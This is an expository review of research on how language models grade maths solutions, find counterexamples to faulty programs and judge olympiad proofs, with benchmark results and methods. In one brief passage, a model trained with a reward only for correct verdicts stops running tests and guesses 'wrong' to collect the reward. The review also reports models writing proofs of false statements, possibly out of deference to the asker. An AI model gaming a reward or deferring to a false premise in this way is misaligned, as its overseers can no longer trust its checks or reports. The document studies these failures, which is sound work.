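The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 label what each model wrote while grading. For closed models, Haiku had only a summary of the reasoning. It recorded whether the model solved the problem first or went through the student's steps, and whether it missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. On VAIR, models often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the student's final answer was wrong.

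The labels are only moderately reliable. On 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, Haiku's labels matched theirs 73% of the time for how the model approached the task and 75% of the time for how it handled the flaw. If Haiku and the researchers had each assigned their approach labels at random, in the same proportions, they would have matched 51% of the time. Haiku labelled the model as solving the problem first in 47 of the examples, while the researchers did so in 38.

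The definition is also flawed, because Haiku's instructions described a model that solves first as one that then "glosses over the student's actual reasoning steps". The label therefore includes the failure and can't show that solving first causes it. Haiku labelled both Astra's toy-car assessment and R1's bike-trip assessment as going through the student's steps, so a model can also excuse a flaw without solving the problem first.

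#### Probing the activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from these numbers. In this case, it estimates the probability that a solution's reasoning is sound:

P(sound) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

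Here h is the list of activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about whether the reasoning is sound, though the model may not use it.

Sun and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the open model gpt-oss-20b had accepted from VAIR solutions it had rejected, using the model's activations at the end of each solution, before it started grading. The probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples from these two groups, but less than half the time on VAIR solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of whether the reasoning is sound.

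Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict rather than the soundness of the solution, since the two always matched in the training examples. It would then fail on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. But the researchers also trained a probe on examples that included such solutions, and it still did little better than chance on them, which is harder to explain this way.

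Results for each type of flaw complicate the picture. The table compares gpt-oss-20b's verdicts with those of a probe trained on all three groups.

| Flaw | Model's verdict correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

The model's activations usually carried information about shuffled steps, even though it rarely penalised them in its verdicts. The researchers think the model detects the flaw and then accepts the solution anyway because the answer is correct. But it may detect the unusual order without classifying it as a mistake, as GPT-5.4's "not ideal" comment suggests.

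#### Swapping in a wrong answer

Probing can show what information is present but not what effect it has, so the researchers tested the effect with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took VAIR solutions that the models had wrongly accepted and raised each whole-number answer by one, which would turn 20 into 21 in the toy-car problem. They ran the model on the altered solution and saved the activations for its answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, replaced the activations for the correct answer with the saved ones, and let the model write its assessment.

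The table shows how often this changed the verdict from sound to flawed. For comparison, it includes the result of changing the written answer directly.

| Model | Written answer changed | Activations swapped in every layer | Activations swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

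The answer clearly affected the verdict. But a solution with a wrong answer should fail however good its reasoning is, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the model had detected the original flaw. In one case, gpt-oss-20b rejected an altered solution because the answer contained 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵. That error was new, and the stated reason was unrelated to the original flaw, a circular argument.

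Many verdicts did not change. When the text contained the wrong answer, Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions and gpt-oss-20b about 30%. A model that reliably solved each problem and compared answers would have rejected nearly all of them. Answer confirmation bias may explain some of these models' mistakes, but the models also made mistakes when there was no correct answer to confirm.

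#### Related shortcuts

Models can also confuse a believable conclusion with a valid argument. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested arguments such as "no dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions. With step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 86.6% of those with true conclusions.

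Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that models represent truth and validity in similar ways. Adding the pattern of activations associated with a true statement could make a model judge an invalid argument valid. This experiment didn't add a new error for the model to catch, so it is more direct evidence than the VAIR patching that a conclusion can distort a model's judgement of the reasoning.

Smaller models may check arithmetic by seeing whether numbers match. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examined four of these models and found that some of their attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) respond to whether a calculated result matches the final answer. This check fails when the result and the final answer contain the same mistake. Altering a few of these heads made the models significantly better at detecting such errors.

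### Telling a checker that the answer is right

Another way to test the effect of the answer is to keep the solution the same and change what the checker believes about it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* with 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions, so the errors were natural. The researchers used separate reviews by physicists and AI models to settle the error labels.

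In one experiment, seven models checked 82 solutions that had bad reasoning and wrong answers. The models reported errors 66 percentage points less often when they were told a solution's wrong answer was correct than when they were shown the real answer. The drop was 39 points compared with when they were shown no reference answer. Claude Fable 5 reported errors 83% of the time with no reference answer and 19% of the time with the false one.

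The checkers even overlooked errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a checker had located the exact first error without a reference answer. It accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when it was given the false reference answer, compared with 2 when it was given the real one.

The prompt warned the checkers that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A checker can reasonably treat a correct answer as some evidence of sound working, but it shouldn't dismiss an error it has located just because the conclusion is right. This experiment added no new errors to the solutions, so it avoids the main weakness of the VAIR patching. However, it tests a checker that relies on what it has been told rather than one that has worked out the answer itself.

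The same influence led checkers to report errors that didn't exist. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and falsely presented a different answer as correct. The checkers reported errors 58 points more often than when they were given the real answer. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, they marked a step in the working as wrong, rather than only the conclusion.

Only 24 of the 237 solutions had a correct answer and a reasoning error. The share of these errors that eight checkers caught fell by 8 points when they were told the correct answer, but the sample was too small to rule out no change. Only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were errors in side remarks, mistakes that the solver later repaired, or calculations that didn't affect the result.

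The effect may be smaller on ordinary errors than on VAIR. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on 400 flawed solutions from PRM800K, half of which had correct final answers. It detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Detection may drop more on VAIR partly because many of its solutions contain no false statements, only missing or out-of-order steps.

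### Models trained to judge reasoning

A process reward model scores each step, so it might seem less likely to be misled by a correct final answer. Sun and colleagues tested three of these models, along with Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each possible grade without writing an explanation. They counted each of the two Qwen process reward models as rejecting a solution if it scored any step below 0.5.

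| What the models had to judge | Correct verdicts, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 79.3–89.8% |
| Bad reasoning, wrong answer | 69.5–93.8% |
| Bad reasoning, right answer (VAIR) | 41.6–67.8% |

The four models detected 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the missing steps. One likely reason is that each remaining step can look correct by itself. A process reward model that gives too little weight to earlier steps won't detect that one is missing.

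Estimated step labels may add to the problem, because a strong model can repair a bad step and reach the correct answer, which makes the step look sound. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this problem while developing the Qwen process reward models that Sun and colleagues later tested. To address it, they kept only the examples where these labels and another model's judgement agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data but couldn't catch mistakes that both methods missed. They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that the models had partly learned to judge the answer.

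Models may detect flawed reasoning more easily when they can compare it with a sound solution. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight decision models, including Jev, pairs of responses that both reached the correct answer. When the researchers broke the reasoning in the better response, the typical model's probability of choosing it fell by 83 percentage points. However, the paper's example of a flaw is a false reason ("3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11"), which is easier to see than a missing step.

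## Showing that a wrong program fails

A maths solution usually ends in one answer, which can be right by luck, but a program has to give the right output for every input its problem allows. A single input on which it fails, called a counterexample, proves the program wrong, and finding one is called "breaking" the program. A computer can confirm the failure by running the program, so nobody has to decide how strict to be about a missing step.

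*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a tiny example. A contest task listed conditions on the smallest and largest numbers in parts of an array and asked for an array that met them, or −1 if none existed. One program passed all the contest's official tests but used 0 to mean "no minimum here", even though the task also allowed 0 as a minimum. For an array of one number whose minimum had to be 0, the program dropped the condition and printed −1, although the array [0] works.

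A judging system confirms a counterexample in three steps:

1. It checks that the input obeys the problem's rules.
2. It runs a trusted correct program to find out what the output should be.
3. It runs the suspect program, which fails if it gives a wrong output, crashes, or uses too much time or memory.

A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is sound. The test also exposes false alarms, because no legal input will break a sound program.

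### The REFUTE benchmark

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare solving with error-finding. Its benchmark, REFUTE, has 324 wrong programs from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers chose recent problems and subtle errors for which human experts had already found a counterexample. Codeforces doesn't publish its longer test inputs in full, so models couldn't look the counterexamples up. Each model read the problem and the wrong program, then wrote a short program to print an input meant to make the wrong program fail.

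OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, showed that 8.6% of the wrong programs fail, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve 48.7% of the problems. Also showing it a correct program raised its score only to 9.3%, or about two more programs. (The paper's 8.9% comes from a different prompt, which included examples.) Reference solutions helped more in the mathematics experiments, but the models still missed many errors.

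A correct program should be very useful to a checker that can run code, because the checker can run both programs on thousands of random inputs and look for different outputs. In this experiment, however, the model could only read the correct program. When Sinha and colleagues separately told models to search with random inputs, most did worse overall, although they found failing inputs for some programs where they hadn't before.

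The solving figure is an estimate based on o3-mini's published Codeforces rating, so it indicates roughly how many problems the model should solve, but not which ones. Assuming the programs were spread evenly across the problems, the model would have broken only about 18% of the programs for problems it could solve (8.6 / 48.7), even if every program it broke belonged to one of those problems. The estimate is too rough to give the exact size of the gap, but it would have to be very wrong for the gap to disappear.

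### Ordinary errors and human experts

The choice of subtle errors probably lowered the scores a good deal. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) also used Codeforces programs, but included many with more obvious errors. With one input per program, 19 models each made between 29% and 44% of the programs fail. These models included several small, general-purpose ones, but not o3-mini.

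Two strong human contestants wrote inputs that broke 93.3% of the programs for a sample of 20 problems. Their success seems to have come from reading the programs. In another task, people and models wrote inputs from the problem alone, and the researchers counted how many wrong programs each input broke.

| | One input, program not shown | One input, program shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 93.3% |
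| Qwen3-32B, the best model | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 36.5% |

Sixteen of the 19 models scored lower when they could read the program they were trying to break. The programs in this second task were a selected subset and may have been harder, so the drop isn't evidence that reading the code lowered the models' scores. But the experts scored 37 points higher on the second task than on the first. The models were apparently writing inputs that tend to make programs fail in general, and could identify little of what was wrong with the particular program they were given.

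People succeed less often in real contests. *Codehacks* (2025) collects over a million attempts by Codeforces users to break one another's programs, and about 40% of the attempts succeeded. The users chose their own targets, often without knowing whether the program was wrong, so this rate isn't comparable with the others.

### Measuring both skills on the same problems

In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested problem solving directly. Their benchmark, UOJ-Bench, comes from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site whose users can try to break each other's full-score programs. It includes 479 programs with overt errors, which the site's standard tests caught, and 1,046 with covert errors, which those tests missed and a user later found. The researchers count only 42 programs with covert errors in REFUTE.

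Each model had one attempt at each task:

| Model | Problems solved | Overt errors: programs broken | Covert errors: programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% |

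Every model broke a larger share of the wrong programs than it solved of the problems, the reverse of the REFUTE result. However, the programs and the solving column draw on different mixes of problems. The solving column covers 672 problems, about half of which are as hard as the last problem in the International Olympiad in Informatics.

The gap between solving and checking almost disappears in a fairer comparison, which is possible for two of the models. Gemini 3 Pro broke 59.7% of the programs with covert errors when it had solved the problem, and 29.7% when it hadn't. Since it broke 44.2% overall, it must have solved the problems behind about 48% of the programs. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 19% solved and 20% broken.

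These results also suggest that a model can solve a problem and still be unable to check a solution to it. Gemini failed to show that the program was wrong in 40% of cases where it had solved the problem. As in the mathematics experiments, problem difficulty could explain the 30-point difference between solved and unsolved problems.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised solutions to some older problems, which may also have inflated some of the solving scores. Among hard problems, models solved fewer of the recent ones, while their success at finding counterexamples stayed steady over the years. Counterexamples are harder to memorise because the site keeps its test inputs private.

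Xu and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models missed more than half of the covert errors in one attempt, which is true of the models in the table but now out of date. In their appendix, GPT-5.2 at high effort broke 54% to 59% of them, depending on how the problem was graded. On the same set, Deng and colleagues report 67.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.0% for GPT-5.5, which did almost as well on covert errors as on overt ones (78.7%).

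### Noticing a fault without proving it

Building a counterexample can be much harder than noticing the error. Gemini 3 Pro failed 100 times to find an input that broke one program, which merged many connections in a network and then divided by a combined value. The program went wrong only if that value was zero modulo 998,244,353. A checker could easily notice that the program never guards against division by zero and still not know how to build a network that causes it.

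Repairs suggest that models fairly often find a fault without finding an input that exposes it. Xu and colleagues asked models to fix 216 of the programs by changing no more than 10% of the code, so that they couldn't simply write a new solution. Gemini repaired 104, including 42 for which it had failed to find an input that broke the program. It may have recognised a familiar fault, such as a subtraction that can give a negative remainder, without working out which inputs would trigger it. It broke another 37 programs but couldn't repair them.

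Deng and colleagues asked the models for a verdict as well as a counterexample. They collected 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, of which a third were correct. The table covers the 630 programs from the harder contests. The models judged these programs without running any code.

| Model | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs the model tried to break | Wrong programs broken |
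|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.6% | 87.3% | 21.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.3% | 82.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6% | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 96.1% | 92.0% |

Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, rejected most of the wrong programs, but also three-quarters of the correct ones. Its low counterexample score is therefore a better measure of its ability to find errors than its verdicts are. The two strongest models could build a counterexample for nearly every wrong program they rejected, so this extra step hardly hindered them. They still raised many false alarms. Opus 4.8 rejected almost a third of the correct programs, and a judging system that required a counterexample would have dismissed those objections.

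A working counterexample doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since a model can find one by chance. Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a version of Qwen3.6-35B, to check programs, and had three competitive programmers review 400 of its diagnoses. Among programs that would compile, Arbiter's counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. Some of that difference was inevitable, because many of the incorrect diagnoses alleged errors in programs that had passed every official test and that Arbiter couldn't make fail. Of the 163 correct diagnoses of a real error, 82% identified the code responsible and 54% also gave enough detail to fix it.

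### How an agent searches for a failing input

A person trying to break a program would normally run it, try a few awkward cases and adjust. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that works in a similar way:

1. **Check the judging tools.** The agent writes illegal inputs that the tools should reject and unusual legal ones that they should accept, and repairs the tools if they get any wrong. People had to help in fewer than 5% of cases.
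2. **Probe the program.** If the agent suspects that the program can't handle a network in separate pieces, it runs the program on two unconnected points. It can also calculate whether a number will grow too large to store or a loop will take too long.
3. **Generate attacks.** Some inputs are as large or extreme as the rules allow, and others target the suspected fault. A special generator attacks programs that use hashing, a way of summarising data as a short number, by finding different data with the same summary.
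4. **Try again.** If an attack fails, the agent uses the result to revise it, up to five times.

The agent's targets were programs that had passed a widely used set of tests but failed the official ones. Using GPT-5 Mini, the agent broke 51.4% of them. That fell to 46.6% without the revision step, while removing any other single component lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing gpt-oss-120b the result of each failed attack helped no more than letting it start over.

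Letting the model reason for longer made far more difference than any of these components. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Shi and colleagues' agent broke 64.8% of the programs when the model's reasoning mode was on and 23.8% when it was off.

The new counterexamples also revealed errors in model-written programs that had been counted as correct. Adding these counterexamples to the tests lowered five models' solving scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points, so weak tests can make the gap between solving and checking look slightly larger than it is.

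### Missing ability or too little effort

When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 100 attempts at each of 100 sampled programs with covert errors, it broke 93 of them, so the model could find most of the errors given enough attempts. If all the programs had been equally hard, four attempts at each would have been enough to break 90% of them, and 100 would have been enough to break them all. A few programs were therefore beyond the model or nearly so.

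At the prices and reply lengths that Xu and colleagues list, each Gemini attempt costs about 26 cents, so 100 attempts cost about $26. Correct programs cost the most to check because the model never finds a counterexample that would end the search early. The researchers estimate that using models to check the site's roughly 100,000 yearly submissions would cost around $100,000, while ordinary tests would cost less than $500.

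With extra attempts, a model can also find errors that nobody knew about. Xu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b try to break 5,060 full-score programs, mostly for problems where users had often found errors before. It eventually broke more than 10% of them, and on about 30 problems it broke more than 5% of the full-score programs. In a random sample of 4,854 full-score programs, it broke 4.1% with ten attempts at each. This model had solved only 12% of the benchmark's problems, so even a fairly weak solver can find errors that the tests and users have missed.

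Tools and training also help. Across both of Deng and colleagues' test sets, Qwen3.6-35B found working counterexamples for 16.1% of the wrong programs by reading alone and 40.6% when it could run code. The trained version, Arbiter, found them for 62.7%. The training reward had to depend mainly on working counterexamples. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running tests, probably because 85% of the training programs were wrong and guessing "wrong" usually earned the reward.

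Effort explains only part of the gap. Even when it could run code, o3-mini scored below 9% on REFUTE, while GPT-5.5 breaks most programs in one attempt without running anything. Models in early 2025 lacked some of the ability, and newer models have gained much of it. For the newer models, most of the remaining gap in programming seems to be a matter of effort. But repeated attempts help in programming because a judging system can pick out the one that works. A model that raises 100 objections to a proof still has to work out which of them, if any, is right.

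## Grading olympiad and research proofs

Most proofs can't be tested by running them, as a program can, or by checking a final answer, so a grader has to read the argument and decide whether each step follows. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test how well models do this on difficult competition problems.

### Marking frontier models' proofs step by step

The researchers took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are ones that strong models make. More than three-quarters of the 200 solutions answer open-ended questions, where knowing the final answer isn't enough to check the work. A team of 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution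 took 90 minutes on average, and each review took another 63.

The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced just 4 sound solutions out of 72.

Hard2Verify sets three tasks. In the first, the checker labels every step as correct or incorrect. The second is a verdict on the whole solution, which the researchers derive from those labels. A solution passes only if every step passes. In the third, the checker names the first wrong step in response to a separate prompt. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

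| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions caught | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 97.6 | 20.3 | 12.0 |

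On the Hard2Verify benchmark, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whether a whole solution was correct but only 69.7 for finding the first error. Judging the whole solution is easier because Hard2Verify counts every step that rests on an error as wrong. The average flawed solution therefore has about five wrong steps, and a checker that rejects any one of them reaches the right verdict.

GPT-5's score rises to 75.7 when the first error is instead read from its step labels. On those labels, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the true first error in only 107 of those 148.

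Weaker checkers approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues note that models that are better at solving hard problems also tend to rank higher as checkers, which fits the view that error-finding improves with solving ability.

The open model Seed-OSS-36B was too lenient as a checker and accepted invalid steps in two solutions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and 2x − 1 are at x = 1. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and dealt with only one of them. Neither step contains a wrong calculation, so a checker has to identify what the step needed to establish.

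Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its balanced F1 for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts was hardly better than a single attempt. The researchers suggest that a checker has to work through a proof in order, and that several rushed readings can't replace this.

### What approving every step would score

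Pandit and colleagues also conclude that models verify better than they solve. When the three solvers checked their own solutions, the share of their labels that matched the experts' (the verifying rate) was nearly always higher than the share of steps they had written correctly (the solving rate).

The bar is very low, though, because approving every step is enough to make the two rates equal. Let p be the share of correct steps in a solution, S the share of those that the checker accepts and F the share of wrong steps that it catches. Then:

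verifying rate = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Suppose a solution has ten steps, six of them correct. The solving rate is 60%, and so is the verifying rate of a checker that approves everything (S = 1 and F = 0). If the checker catches one of the four wrong steps and approves the other nine steps, its verifying rate rises to 70%. By this measure it verifies better than it solves, although it missed three of the four errors.

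The verifying rate is higher than the share of steps the solvers wrote correctly whenever the checker catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B met this condition even though it caught only 10.1% of the wrong steps across the whole benchmark. It accepted 98.4% of the correct steps, so it agreed with the experts on 61.4% of all steps, while the three solvers had written 58.1% of them correctly.

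The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 87.8%, far more than a grader could get by approving everything. The solving rate can also overstate how well models solve problems, since a proof with nine good steps out of ten may prove nothing, so whole solutions give a better comparison. The three frontier models produced a sound solution 21% of the time, while GPT-5's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. GPT-5 could evidently judge many proofs of a kind that strong models usually fail to write, which does support the view that checking is easier than solving.

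The benchmark doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't report how often checkers catch errors in solutions to problems they have solved themselves. The high scores also may not carry over to other proofs, since the newer GPT-5.5 did much worse on Kong and colleagues' doctoral-level proofs.

### Trusting a judge when sound proofs are rare

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tried using GPT-5 to save labour in grading proofs and found it unreliable. The weaker open model gpt-oss-120b had written 24 proofs for each of the two hardest problems they chose from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, accepted 7.

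GPT-5 gave 41 right verdicts out of 48, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), but none of the proofs was sound, so every proof it recommended was wrong. Showing it a correct solution didn't prevent these errors. Taking a majority vote over five judgements didn't either, which suggests that GPT-5 kept making the same misjudgements.

A person who keeps generating proofs until a judge accepts one can quickly end up with a flawed proof. If each flawed proof had a 14.6% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, the judge would accept at least one of 24 flawed proofs about 98% of the time.

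Even with a better judge, an accepted proof is less likely to be sound when sound proofs are rare. On Hard2Verify, where 21% of the solutions were sound, 78% of the solutions GPT-5 accepted were sound. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 60% if one proof in ten were sound, and to 22% if one in fifty were.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also found that a grader can score well without following the mathematics. They examined a test set of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection with human verdicts. Their crudest grader applied three rules:

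1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", reject the proof.
2. Otherwise, if the text contains a line of three hyphens, accept it.
3. Otherwise, reject it.

The rules were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. They work because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the sound proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

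The human verdicts have an estimated accuracy of 90.4%, so a model that scores 88% on this set may be close to the highest score the labels can measure. High accuracy on one collection of proofs is weak evidence that a grader reads arguments well, unless each solver contributed both sound and flawed proofs.

### Deciding how much a flawed proof is worth

Olympiad graders give each solution between 0 and 7 points, so they have to decide how much credit a failed argument deserves. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found in *RefGrader* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much worse at assigning partial credit than at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones. They tested it on two sets of model-written solutions with human grades, one covering 90 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists and the other from MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematics problems.

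When Gemini was given only the problem and the solution, its grades on the MathArena set were off by 2.3 points on average. It came within one point of the human grade 32% of the time, compared with the 56% it would have reached by giving every solution the most common grade.

Most of Gemini's grading error came from giving poor solutions too many points. It rarely gave fewer than 3 points to a solution with partial progress, and it often gave too much credit to solutions that deserved almost nothing. A pass-or-fail test would count a grade of 3 for a worthless proof as correct, because 3 is well below full marks, so a model can reliably flag wrong proofs and still grade them badly.

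The researchers think partial credit is hard when the grader can't complete the proof by the route the solver chose. Knowing a different solution doesn't show how far along that route the solver got. Their system, Ref-Grader, therefore works as follows:

1. It groups known solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the one it has to grade.
2. It breaks the matching solution into its main ideas.
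3. It divides the 7 points among those ideas.
4. It looks for errors in the solution and for conflicts with the reference, then awards points under the scheme.

The table shows agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The Ref-Grader results are for the version that awards more points for ideas that are harder to find.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro used | MathArena | Olympiad shortlists |
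|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| With a matching reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| With a reference and a marking scheme | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The marking scheme improved grading more than the reference solution did on both sets, but Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that neither much improved pass-or-fail verdicts on proofs. The two results are compatible because the grader must still judge whether each step is valid, although a marking scheme sets how many points each part of a proof is worth.

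The agreement measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Each pair of grades i and j adds (i − j)² / 49 to the disagreement. Grades of 6 and 7 therefore add 1/49, and grades of 0 and 7 add 1.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the same measure to compare models with people. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors, most often logical gaps and misapplied theorems, that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions. They gave identical grades to 58% of them and were within a point of each other on 85%, for a kappa of 0.76.

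None of the 20 models matched that agreement. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, all of them stayed below 0.70, which some testing specialists treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Without those aids, the best reached 0.53. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, however, agreed with the experts slightly better without them, and the researchers found that such small models often failed to follow the reference solution.

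The models were also generous here. Given the marking scheme, 18 of the 20 gave too many points on average. GPT-5 was about 1 point too high and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4. This may be partly because a proof with a gap in a basic step also loses marks in later parts of the scheme, so a grader who treats the gap as an isolated mistake will deduct too little.

Forty-eight solutions to six problems are a small sample, and planting errors in a model answer may produce proofs unlike those that students or models write. To make more examples, the researchers built TROJAN, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserts errors to reach a target grade, criticises the result and revises it. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs came within a point of the intended grade 83% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues also had models defend every possible grade before choosing one, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from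 0.30 to 0.57, still well below the experts'.

Newer models may already do better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena, compares three models as graders of the 2026 USAMO. The columns show the average score that each grader gave to each solver.

| Solver | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
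| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's grades were very close to the final grades, but the human reviewers started from the automated grades and may have let some of the same errors stand. Ospanov and colleagues' experts graded independently, so theirs is the stricter comparison. The other two graders overrated the weaker solvers by 6 to 19 points but hardly misjudged the strongest, since a lenient grader can make few mistakes when almost every proof is good.

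### Proving statements that are false

MathArena also has a test, BrokenArXiv, that checks whether a model can detect that a proof can't exist. The researchers take results from recent research papers, alter each statement so that it becomes false, for example by reversing an implication, and ask the model to prove it. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or states that it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. Another model marks the replies. It only has to determine whether a reply claims a proof, and the researchers found it almost perfectly accurate at that.

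| Model | 2026 USAMO score | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |

The two columns rank the models almost identically, as expected if both skills draw on the same ability. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were only 3 points apart on the olympiad and 34 points apart on false statements. GPT-5.4 could write excellent proofs of true statements, yet it also offered proofs of most of the false ones.

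The test doesn't directly measure how well a model checks someone else's work, because the model isn't given a flawed proof to grade. The request also implies that the statement is true. A model may fail because it defers to the person asking, or because it writes a bad argument and doesn't notice. Either weakness would matter in a grader, since flawed proofs are also presented as correct.

### What formal checking replaces

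Mathematicians can avoid relying on a judge's reading if they write a proof in a language that a computer can check. The most widely used system is Lean, which dates from 2013. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules, the assumptions, and results already in its library, so confident wording has no effect and a proof with a missing step is rejected.

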